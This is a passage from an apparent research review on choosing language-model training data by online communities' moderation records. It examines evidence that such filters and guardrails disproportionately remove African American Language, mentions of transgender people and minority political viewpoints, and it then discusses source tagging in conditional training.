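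A more careful classifier could assess whether each concession or refusal to concede was justified. This requires determining who was right, which is feasible for arithmetic or programming but often not for politics or personal advice. Selecting whole communities makes the most sense for those harder subjects, if the developer can find communities whose members change their minds for good reasons. Moderation records are little help in finding them, because moderators remove abuse and spam but seldom remove comments for being stubborn. Deltas, which members of r/ChangeMyView award to comments that changed their minds, are closer to what the developer needs.

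## Evidence on the exclusion of dialects and identity groups

The proposal's fifth premise is that losing speakers and viewpoints is acceptable or can be repaired. No known study has measured which groups would lose text if a developer selected communities by their moderation history. The nearest evidence comes from audits of filters applied to individual pages or sentences.

### C4's word list

C4's developers dropped every web page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list, first compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, includes ordinary words such as "sex". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

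The team grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive. Some of the removed pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

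Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's variety of English, using a detector that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the tweets' locations. The list removed 42% of the pages labelled as African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. It removed 32% of the pages labelled as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English.

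### What quality filters prefer

Quality filters can favour some groups' writing in subtler ways. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and applied it to student newspapers from American high schools. Among 968 schools, newspapers from those in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

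These effects were modest. An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a degree, or a doubling of home values, was associated with a one-point rise in a newspaper's average quality score (out of 100). All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between newspapers. Topic mattered more. An opinion piece about the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower, which suggests that forum posts would also tend to score lower. The filter scored reliable and unreliable news sites about equally, so it wasn't selecting for accuracy.

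In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. They tested ten filters that select pages for quality or for English. Using a GPT-3-style filter to drop the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 38% of news correspondents' pages.

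One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from eastern Asia as pages from northern Europe. Some of the removed Asian pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the filter misclassified as foreign text. Some expected biases did not appear. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

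*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on these two studies when it warns that quality filters exclude some communities. Newer measurements suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the filter. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests on web text from 2024, C4's word list removed 4.2% of sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. A quality filter that favoured pages resembling those linked from Reddit removed 33.1% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 44.6% of those that mentioned Western men. Quality filters remove far more text than harm filters, so they may have more influence on which groups remain in the data.

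### African American Language in 12 corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed audit of a single dialect, African American Language (AAL). They ran the detector used by Dodge and colleagues on 12 open corpora and, as a baseline, on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages. They counted a document as AAL if the detector rated AAL as its most likely variety. They used samples of the four largest corpora. The table gives ten of the 13 results.

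| Corpus | How it selects text | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Keeps only highly educational pages | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | Favours pages that resemble Wikipedia or its sources | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Favours pages that resemble r/ExplainLikeImFive answers and synthetic instructions | 0.01% |
| OpenWebText | Keeps pages that Reddit users upvoted | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | Filters web pages for quality | 0.03% |
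| C4 | Filters web pages with rules and the word list | 0.07% |
| C4 without the word list | Filters web pages with rules | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | Filters web pages with rules and blocks listed websites | 0.12% |
| Dolma | Includes Reddit but excludes listed subreddits | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | Filters very little | 0.18% |

Corpora with stricter filters tend to contain less AAL, but they also draw on different sources. The two versions of C4 allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the word list was applied. Applying it reduced the number of AAL documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a 37% loss, close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found.

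Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented compared with the American population. A better comparison would be with how much of what people write online is in AAL, which nobody seems to know. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often people use it with chatbots. It searched 162,842 opening messages for grammatical features of AAL and found them in 0.50%. That is higher than AAL's share of any of the corpora, but the methods differ, because this search looked for individual features and the corpus figures come from labeling whole documents.

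### Checking the detector

The counts depend on a detector trained on tweets, so Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They confirmed features of AAL in fewer than half:

| Detector's probability that a text is AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts with AAL features, according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
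| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Native speakers agreed with the detector less often as its confidence increased. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which contain words that the detector associates with AAL but no AAL grammar.

Weighting each row by its number of documents gives an overall confirmation rate of about 42%. If that rate held for every document labelled AAL, the true share in C4 would be about 0.03%. But these rows cover only about 60,000 of the 280,604 labelled documents. Nobody checked the rest, which had probabilities below 0.5. The readers also saw only texts the detector had picked out, so the check can't measure how much AAL the detector missed.

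Much of the confirmed AAL may not represent how its speakers write. The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were probably not written by native speakers. They thought most of these were machine-written, and others were posts by companies imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents labelled AAL in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The readers also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than chance, so that figure is unreliable.

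The word list also changed which kinds of AAL remained. Before filtering, the most common feature was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running". The list reduced the frequency of every feature the team tracked, this one especially sharply. Since the use of such features varies by region and class, the list may have removed more text by some AAL speakers than by others.

### How 16 filters score the dialect

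Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on two equal samples from RedPajama-v2, one of likely AAL and one of likely White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. They put the filters' scores on a common scale and found that 13 of the 16 gave the AAL sample a lower average score, so those filters would tend to remove more of it.

Two problems make this result less certain. The team used only texts that the detector gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL, but native speakers had confirmed AAL in fewer than a third of C4's texts in that range. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect lists of search terms rather than dialect. The AAL texts were also about 35% shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that most model-based filters favour longer pages.

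A second test mostly avoided this problem by using AAL from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcribed conversations above both tweets and song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so the team suggests that a developer's choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a corpus more than the filters do. This matters for the proposal because choosing communities is a way of choosing sources.

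Removing a dialect from pretraining data could make a model worse at responding to the people who use it. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a study in which native speakers judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to prompts in ten varieties of English. They rated replies to the less prestigious varieties as more stereotyping and condescending. The study did not trace this to missing pretraining text, and both models are old. Adding more AAL would not necessarily please its speakers. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. A model may still need AAL in its corpus to understand the dialect, even if it doesn't need to write in it.

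### Mentions of transgender people and women

Filters can also remove text *about* a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl. They also tested three guardrails, which are classifiers that block unsafe requests or answers once a model is in use. One of the filters was HateBERT, which Caselli and colleagues trained on messages from banned subreddits.

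| System | Type | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

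C4's list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people much more often than mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. C4's list flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

According to the paper, these percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, not of all such sentences, which explains why they are so high. This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that the filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about group A, and C4's list flags 77 of those 100. For group B, the filters flag 200 of 1,000 sentences, and the list flags 97 of those 200. The list's share of flagged sentences is higher for group A (77%) than for group B (48.5%), but it removes a smaller share of all sentences about A (7.7%) than about B (9.7%).

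The published rates don't quite fit the paper's description either. For cisgender mentions, the four filters' rates add up to only 77%, although every sentence should have been flagged at least once. What Dodge and colleagues found about sexual orientation makes the finding about C4's list plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

HateBERT flagged only about one sentence in a thousand for either group, which left almost no room for a difference between them. The result is therefore weak evidence that a filter built from banned communities treats transgender people more fairly than a word list does. HateBERT also classifies individual sentences, and a rule that drops whole communities could have quite different effects even if it used the same list of bans.

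Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged, and they agreed 85% of the time. One such sentence described a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. These figures overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary text, because the team chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The team also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it was toxic.

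### How moderation records could repeat these losses

A developer who selects communities by moderation history doesn't have to filter text with a word list, but the communities' moderators may already have used one. For example, if members of a subreddit use reclaimed slurs among themselves, an AutoModerator rule against those words can raise the subreddit's removal rate even if the members treat one another well.

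The clearest evidence that automated moderation mistakes harmless comments for hateful ones because of the words they contain comes from Twitch, a live video site. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to private channels that used Twitch's own moderation tool, AutoMod. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of hateful comments, but it removed all of them when the team added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to educate people or express pride.

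*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) also found that Twitter's abuse model wrongly penalised identity terms, reclaimed words and replies that opposed abuse. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites earlier work in which Black and transgender users were more likely than others to have acceptable posts removed. It warns that moderators and classifiers can mistake an account of experiencing racism for a racist remark.

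This evidence does not show how much dialect affects removals on Reddit. AutoMod uses machine learning, while Reddit's moderators write their own AutoModerator rules. Moderators of a Black or LGBTQ community can therefore allow words that another forum would block. No known audit has tested whether AutoModerator removes AAL more often than other English.

Dolma's rule against subreddits with many posts tagged as adult content could also exclude forums about sexual health or LGBTQ life. In a related case, Reddit began checking users' ages in the United Kingdom in July 2025 to comply with a new law. According to the EFF (2025), a digital rights group that opposes such laws, users reported that the checks covered LGBTQ support forums, r/periods and r/sexualassault, as well as r/poker and r/vexillology, a forum about flags.

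The reports show how broadly a platform can restrict whole communities, but they are not a systematic count, and the law covers much more than sexual content. No known study has counted how many sexual-health or LGBTQ subreddits Dolma's rule excluded. A researcher with an archive of Reddit posts could probably do so by calculating the share of tagged posts in each subreddit.

Attacks by outsiders can also damage a community's moderation record. In the summer of 2021, people and bots flooded Twitch channels with hateful messages in attacks known as hate raids. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023) found in *Hate Raids on Twitch* that the attackers disproportionately targeted streamers who identified themselves as Black or LGBTQ. The targeted communities responded by moderating more heavily.

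Suppose members of a forum write 10,000 comments in a month and moderators remove 100 of them. The next month, the same happens, but raiders also post 2,000 hateful comments, of which moderators remove 1,900. The removal rate rises from 1% to about 17%, although only 1% of the surviving comments come from raiders. A developer who treated removals as a sign of bad behaviour would penalise the forum because it was attacked and its moderators removed most of the hateful comments.

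Nobody appears to have measured how much of the removed text in minority communities comes from outsiders. If copies of the removed comments survive, a developer could estimate this share by checking whether the people who wrote them had taken part in the community before.

### When a dialect is concentrated in a few communities

Excluding communities can remove a much larger share of a dialect than of the whole corpus. Consider a hypothetical corpus of 100 million documents, one million of them in a particular dialect. If a developer drops ten communities that together have 500,000 documents, half of them in the dialect, this removes 0.5% of the corpus but 25% of the documents in the dialect.

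| | In the dialect | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Documents dropped | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Share lost | 25% | 0.25% |

The developer has removed only 0.5% of the corpus, but a quarter of the dialect. If m is the share of the corpus that the developer drops, q is the dialect's share of the dropped text and p is its share of the whole corpus, then

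share of the dialect lost = m × q ÷ p

share of everything else lost = m × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)

In the example, the dialect's rate of loss is 99 times that of other text. C4's word list removed AAL at about seven times the rate of white-aligned English, though it removed a larger share of the dialect than was lost in the example. The harm depends on how concentrated the dialect is in the dropped communities. If it had made up only 1% of them, as it did of the corpus, the dialect and other text would each have lost 0.5%.

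There is little evidence about how concentrated African American Language (AAL) is in particular online communities. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the AAL documents in C4 to categories of popular websites. Most of those came from entertainment sites, and many others from a technology category that includes social media and forums. No known study has counted AAL by subreddit.

A developer could estimate q for the largest communities on an exclusion list before dropping them. The detector alone would not be accurate enough, because it would overestimate the amount of AAL in a forum full of rappers' names, so native AAL speakers would have to read a sample from each community.

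### Could selecting communities protect dialects?

Selecting by community might instead preserve a dialect. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored AAL lower than White Mainstream English, and C4's word list removed more than a third of the AAL. If a developer kept every comment from a well-run community of AAL speakers, no classifier could discard any for their grammar or vocabulary. Moderators who share the members' dialect may also distinguish insults from jokes better than a general-purpose classifier does. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation misses how much communities differ in their attitudes to reclaimed language.

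This protection would work only if selection by community replaced the page-level filters. Developers would probably use both, which would compound the losses. If a developer dropped the ten communities in the example and then applied a word list that removed 42% of the remaining dialect text, 43.5% of the original dialect text would remain (0.75 × 0.58). Keeping good communities whole would also not protect people who write in the dialect elsewhere.

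The existing corpora show no sign of such a benefit. Dolma includes Reddit text except from a list of excluded subreddits, and RefinedWeb excludes Reddit altogether, yet the detector labelled 0.12% of the documents in each as AAL. This is a weak test because Reddit supplies only part of Dolma, and Dolma's developers also used a toxicity classifier and dropped short comments.

Researchers could run a better test by starting with one collection of forum text and removing the same amount of it in two ways, once by dropping communities with poor moderation records and once with a toxicity classifier. Native speakers could then read samples of what each method removed and estimate how much of the dialect was lost. The researchers would also need to compare how much hostile text each method removed, since a method could preserve a dialect only because it misses hostile text.

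## Evidence on the exclusion of viewpoints

A community's moderation history can affect which political opinions reach a training corpus in three ways. Moderators may remove opinions they oppose. A platform may sanction more people or communities on one side of politics than on the other. Members who think that most others disagree with them may keep quiet. A developer who selects communities by their records would inherit all three effects but could not detect the third from the records, because opinions that members never post leave neither comments nor removals.

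### Removal of opposing opinions

Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan looked for political bias in the removal of comments from 1.2 million Reddit users. They estimated political leanings from the comments' language and from network analysis. In their abstract, which Mesazona's *New Analysis* (2024) reprints, they report that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. The abstract doesn't give the size of the difference.

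The study covered more than a hundred communities, and Huang said the bias was not limited to one side, according to *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024). Even so, if most moderators lean left and all are equally biased against their opponents, right-leaning comments will be removed more often. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), users averaged 58 and moderators 62, according to *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024).

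People may also be ruder when they argue against a forum's majority, so a fair test for bias has to compare equally civil comments. In the experiments reported in *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, participants deleted more of the comments that opposed their cause, even when those comments were courteous. The bias was stronger among people who saw the cause as part of their identity. This group deleted almost 30% of opposing comments and about 16% of agreeable ones, according to Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*.

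The participants were not real moderators, who often work in teams and can overrule one another. But Alipour and colleagues found that disputes between moderators were often about what a user had intended, and a moderator's politics could easily influence that judgement.

Biased removal has to be severe to change the balance of the surviving text much. Suppose 200 of a forum's 1,000 comments oppose the moderators' politics. At the experiment's removal rates, 30% for opposing comments and 16% for the rest, the opposing share would fall from 20% to 17.2%. At rates of 10% and 5%, it would fall only to 19.1%.

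Developers can't easily identify biased moderators from members' complaints. Weld and colleagues tried to train a classifier to recognise complaints about biased moderation, but it was too unreliable to use.

### Unequal sanctions and unequal conduct

If a platform sanctions one side more often, it may be biased, or that side may break the rules more often. *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* separates these possibilities with two tests:

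independence: P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

separation: P(removed | left, conduct) = P(removed | right, conduct)

Independence requires equal removal rates for the two sides. Separation requires equal rates only for comments with the same conduct.

Suppose people on the left and right each post 10,000 comments, and 2% of the left's comments and 4% of the right's break a rule. If moderators remove half of each side's violations, the left loses 100 comments and the right loses 200. Removal is then not independent of viewpoint, although moderators treated both sides' violations alike. If they instead removed half of the left's violations and a quarter of the right's, each side would lose 100 comments, even though the moderators were more lenient towards the right.

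Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, tested whether political leaning affected the moderation of 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos. Comments on right-leaning videos were more likely to be missing, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared comments similar in features such as hate speech. However, they classified the politics of the video, not of the commenter, who may have been criticising it. Such a comparison also inherits any bias in its measure of conduct. If a hate speech classifier wrongly flags one side's ordinary vocabulary, removing comments that use it will look justified.

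Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, measured conduct on X using Community Notes instead of the judgments of professional fact-checkers. Users can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and the platform rates it as helpful only if people who usually disagree with one another approve of it. The team analysed 218,382 notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed.

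Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted proposed notes and 70% of those whose notes were rated helpful, so they received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats. About half of this gap comes from people proposing more notes on Republicans' posts, and the rest from those notes being more likely to win approval from both sides. Bias among the people proposing notes could explain the extra proposals, but it doesn't explain the higher approval rate well. A random sample of posts contained more by Democrats, so the gap isn't due to Republicans posting more.

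The ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when the team used only one method of inferring party, so its size is uncertain. The study measured misleading posts, not hostility, so a developer who excluded communities for spreading falsehoods would have more reason to expect a partisan imbalance than one who excluded them for personal attacks.

There is some evidence that toxicity and unreliable news go together on Reddit. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) scored 1.6 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 for toxicity. Comments on articles from unreliable news sites were more common in right-leaning subreddits. Within individual subreddits, these comments were 32% more likely to be toxic than comments on articles from reliable sites. A rule based only on toxicity could therefore affect right-leaning subreddits more. The finding depends on published lists of unreliable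 sites, whose compilers may have political leanings.

Excluding whole communities can magnify a modest difference in conduct. Suppose the share of comments that violate the rules is normally distributed across communities, with a mean of 4% in left-leaning communities and 5% in right-leaning ones, and a standard deviation of two percentage points in each group. Excluding communities above 8% would remove 2.3% of the left-leaning communities and 6.7% of the right-leaning ones. Right-leaning communities would be excluded at almost three times the rate, although their average violation rate is only 25% higher.

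Reddit's mass ban of 2020 closed forums on both the left and the right, but this doesn't prove that Reddit applied its policy evenly. Researchers would have to compare the banned forums with equally abusive ones that Reddit left open.

### Opinions that members don't post

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) surveyed members of political subreddits about opinions they held but might not post. The "spiral of silence" is the theory that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their opinion look even rarer and discourages others from voicing it.

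The team had GPT-4 propose contentious topics, such as abortion rights and military spending, and active members confirmed that the topics suited their subreddits. Participants then chose a side, judged whether most members agreed with them and rated how likely they were to post their view. The analysis used 439 responses from 58 people about 12 subreddits. It excluded views that participants thought the subreddit shouldn't allow, so the reluctance to post that it measured wasn't just obedience to the rules.

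Participants said they were likely to post their view in 27.9% of cases when they thought they were in the minority. The paper gives the figure for majority views as 52.8% in one place and 47.2% in another. The last two figures add up to 100%, so one is probably the share of cases in which participants would not post.

Self-silencing could distort a corpus more than biased removal does. If 20% of members hold a minority opinion and everyone posts at the stated rates, that opinion would make up 12% or 13% of the comments. In the earlier example, moderators who removed opposing comments at twice the usual rate reduced a 20% share to 19.1%. The comparison is rough because people may not post as often as they say they would.

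The survey also gives developers a reason to be wary of strict moderation. People with minority views were less willing to post in subreddits that removed more submissions, although Zhao and colleagues had expected strict moderation to make them feel safer. Each standard deviation increase in the removal rate was associated with a drop in their willingness of about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, relative to people with majority views. With only 12 subreddits, this correlation can't show that removals made people less willing to post. The highest removal rate, 41.5%, was in r/changemyview, a forum that a developer might otherwise choose because its users often concede good points.

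Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence that removal discourages speech. They compared people whose comments moderators had removed with similar people whose comments had not been removed, and found that removal reduced how much people later said about politics in the same subreddit.

Even a rule that targets only toxicity could silence a civil minority, according to a mathematical model by Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*. In the model, readers dislike both toxic posts and posts from the other side:

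reader's utility = −α × (1 if the writer is from the other side) − (1 − α) × (1 if the post is toxic) + random variation

Here α is the weight that readers give to ideology. When moderators remove toxic posts, the remaining posts reach more readers. This encourages writers in the majority, because most of the new readers agree with them, but it can discourage writers in the minority, who attract more hostility.

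For example, suppose 70% of readers belong to side A and 30% to side B, and every reader approves of posts from their own side and disapproves of the rest. If a civil post's audience grows from 100 to 130, a side A writer's approvals exceed disapprovals by 52 instead of 40. A side B writer's disapprovals exceed approvals by 52 instead of 40, and that writer may stop posting. The effect appears in the model when ideological hostility is strong and the two sides are very unequal in size. The model shows that a neutral rule can have this effect, but Bao and Liu didn't test it on data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

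Votes record some of the opinions that are missing from comments. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' survey said they would probably upvote 65.4% of comments that expressed their minority views. But a corpus is made of the text of comments, so it lacks any view that nobody wrote, even if people would have upvoted it.

### The political content of training corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured the political balance of the finished corpora. They sampled documents from the training data of three families of open models, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (which included non-political text), and one of them settled disagreements.

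| Corpus | Training stage and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
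| Dolci DPO | Preference training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Post-training data had less political content than pretraining data but leaned further left. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher than those measured, because the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often. On news articles that people had labelled, it recognised 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

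Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, using different wordings and instructions. For the corpora, another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy:

corpus position = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

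The average correlation between a model's positions and those of its training data was 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.96 between the supervised fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

These correlations can't show that a particular corpus gave a model its opinions. Each is based on only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The experiments that trained models on partisan tweets and subreddits are better evidence that political text can change a model's answers.

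The leftward tilt also doesn't depend on forums, since RefinedWeb excludes Reddit yet leans further left than Dolma 3. Dropping communities could still add to this imbalance. If a developer removed a tenth of Dolma 3's right-leaning documents and none of its left-leaning ones, its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from 1.77 to 1.97.

No ratio of left- to right-leaning text is obviously correct. Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should document what their corpora contain, and they don't recommend equal amounts of each.

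### Can a rule about conduct be neutral?

One side of the dispute holds that excluding abusive communities is neutral as long as the rule concerns conduct. On this view, if one political group loses more communities because its members post more abuse, the remedy is for them to stop, and requiring equal losses would mean tolerating worse conduct from that group. Renault and colleagues similarly argue that unbiased enforcement against false content will fall more heavily on whichever party shares more of it.

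The other side replies that somebody has to decide what counts as bad conduct, and different groups would write different rules. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* includes a survey of 3,057 people about what would make them block, mute or unfollow someone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would block people for sharing content that was false, nasty, racist or sexist, while Republicans were more likely to say so about "woke" content. A policy against hate speech with no rule against "woke" content is therefore closer to Democrats' priorities. Some conduct rules also protect the people who enforce them, as when moderators remove criticism of moderators.

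A defender of conduct rules could answer that the two lists are not equivalent, because "nasty" describes how someone speaks while "woke" describes a viewpoint. The distinction works well for insults and threats, which people can recognise whatever the topic. It works less well for hate speech, because a claim about immigrants or transgender people can both attack a group and form part of a policy argument. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which matters more.

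Survey evidence suggests that people disagree about moderation rules more than they favour their own side when applying them. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Republicans and Democrats differed substantially over what to remove, but the account's partisanship had little or no effect on their decisions. Favouritism may be stronger when people judge opinions about a cause they care about, as the participants who deleted opposing comments in the moderation experiments did.

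A developer could narrow the dispute by borrowing the method behind Community Notes. People with different politics would judge a sample from each community, and the developer would exclude a community only if both sides found it abusive. This would make it harder for one group to impose its standard, but it would keep any community whose abuse one side was willing to excuse.

A ban can be a poor reason to discard a community's archive, even if both sides consider the ban fair, because the opinions its members expressed civilly may be rare elsewhere in the corpus.

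### US procurement rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models US federal agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply them.

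The principles concern a model's outputs. As MeriTalk quotes the memo, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". That wording doesn't specify which text developers must include in a corpus or require equal amounts from each side.

Disclosure may give agencies some information about how vendors select data. According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, the minimum information that vendors must supply includes "model, system and/or data cards". A data card describes a dataset and could reveal which communities were excluded, but "and/or" suggests that a vendor could provide a model card instead. Hickok (2026) also criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

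The memo has been in force since March 2026 and is due to lapse in December 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*). Agencies are still turning the policy into contract terms. The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, set its AI contract language to take effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies had raised concerns about an earlier draft of that language, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers on 23 October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

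The two principles therefore apply to data selection only indirectly. A developer could exclude a political forum because of abuse and still comply if the model's answers remained neutral. If the exclusion slanted those answers, the model could violate the neutrality principle even though the selection rule was not based on politics.

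## Experiments that label, reweight or rewrite community text instead of excluding it

A developer could label a community's text by source, change how often it appears in training, or have another model rewrite the worst of it. All three methods lose less text than excluding the community. But labelling and reweighting leave hostile writing in the training data, so the model may still learn to produce it.

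### How a tag works

In conditional training, a developer places a short tag, such as the name of the source subreddit, before each document. The model learns to predict each token from the tag and the earlier tokens. After training, a user who wants a particular kind of text puts the matching tag before the prompt.

Suppose 90% of the comments in a corpus come from civil forums, where 2% of comments are insults, and 10% come from a hostile forum, where 30% are insults. A model trained without forum tags would write an insult 4.8% of the time (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%). A model trained with each comment tagged by forum would write one 2% of the time when given a civil forum's tag and 30% of the time when given the hostile forum's tag.

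The tag should matter most after a hostile prompt. If the prompt is an insult, the probability that the text comes from the hostile forum rises from 10% to 62.5% (0.03 ÷ 0.048). A model trained without tags that had learned this pattern would respond with another insult 19.5% of the time. Adding the civil forum's tag to the prompt would keep the rate at 2%, provided that insults there don't provoke more insults.

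### Early experiments with tags

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text, including posts from 45 subreddits. Every training sequence began with a code for its source. Given the prompt "My neighbor is", the model wrote about a jerk under the "Relationships" code and about a threatened lawsuit under the "Legal" code. According to *BOLD* (2021), the "Opinion" code stood for r/changemyview, so a user could already request text in the style of a forum whose members often concede points.

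Gehman and colleagues found that, without a prompt, CTRL wrote less toxic text under its Wikipedia code than under its code for ordinary web pages. Adding a prompt removed most of this advantage. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 82% under the Wikipedia code and 85% under the web code.

The same team trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, either with tags that marked text as toxic or non-toxic, or on non-toxic text alone. The table shows how often at least one of 25 outputs was toxic:

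| Further training of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Tagged text, with the non-toxic tag supplied at use | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Non-toxic text only | 9% | 23% | 59% |

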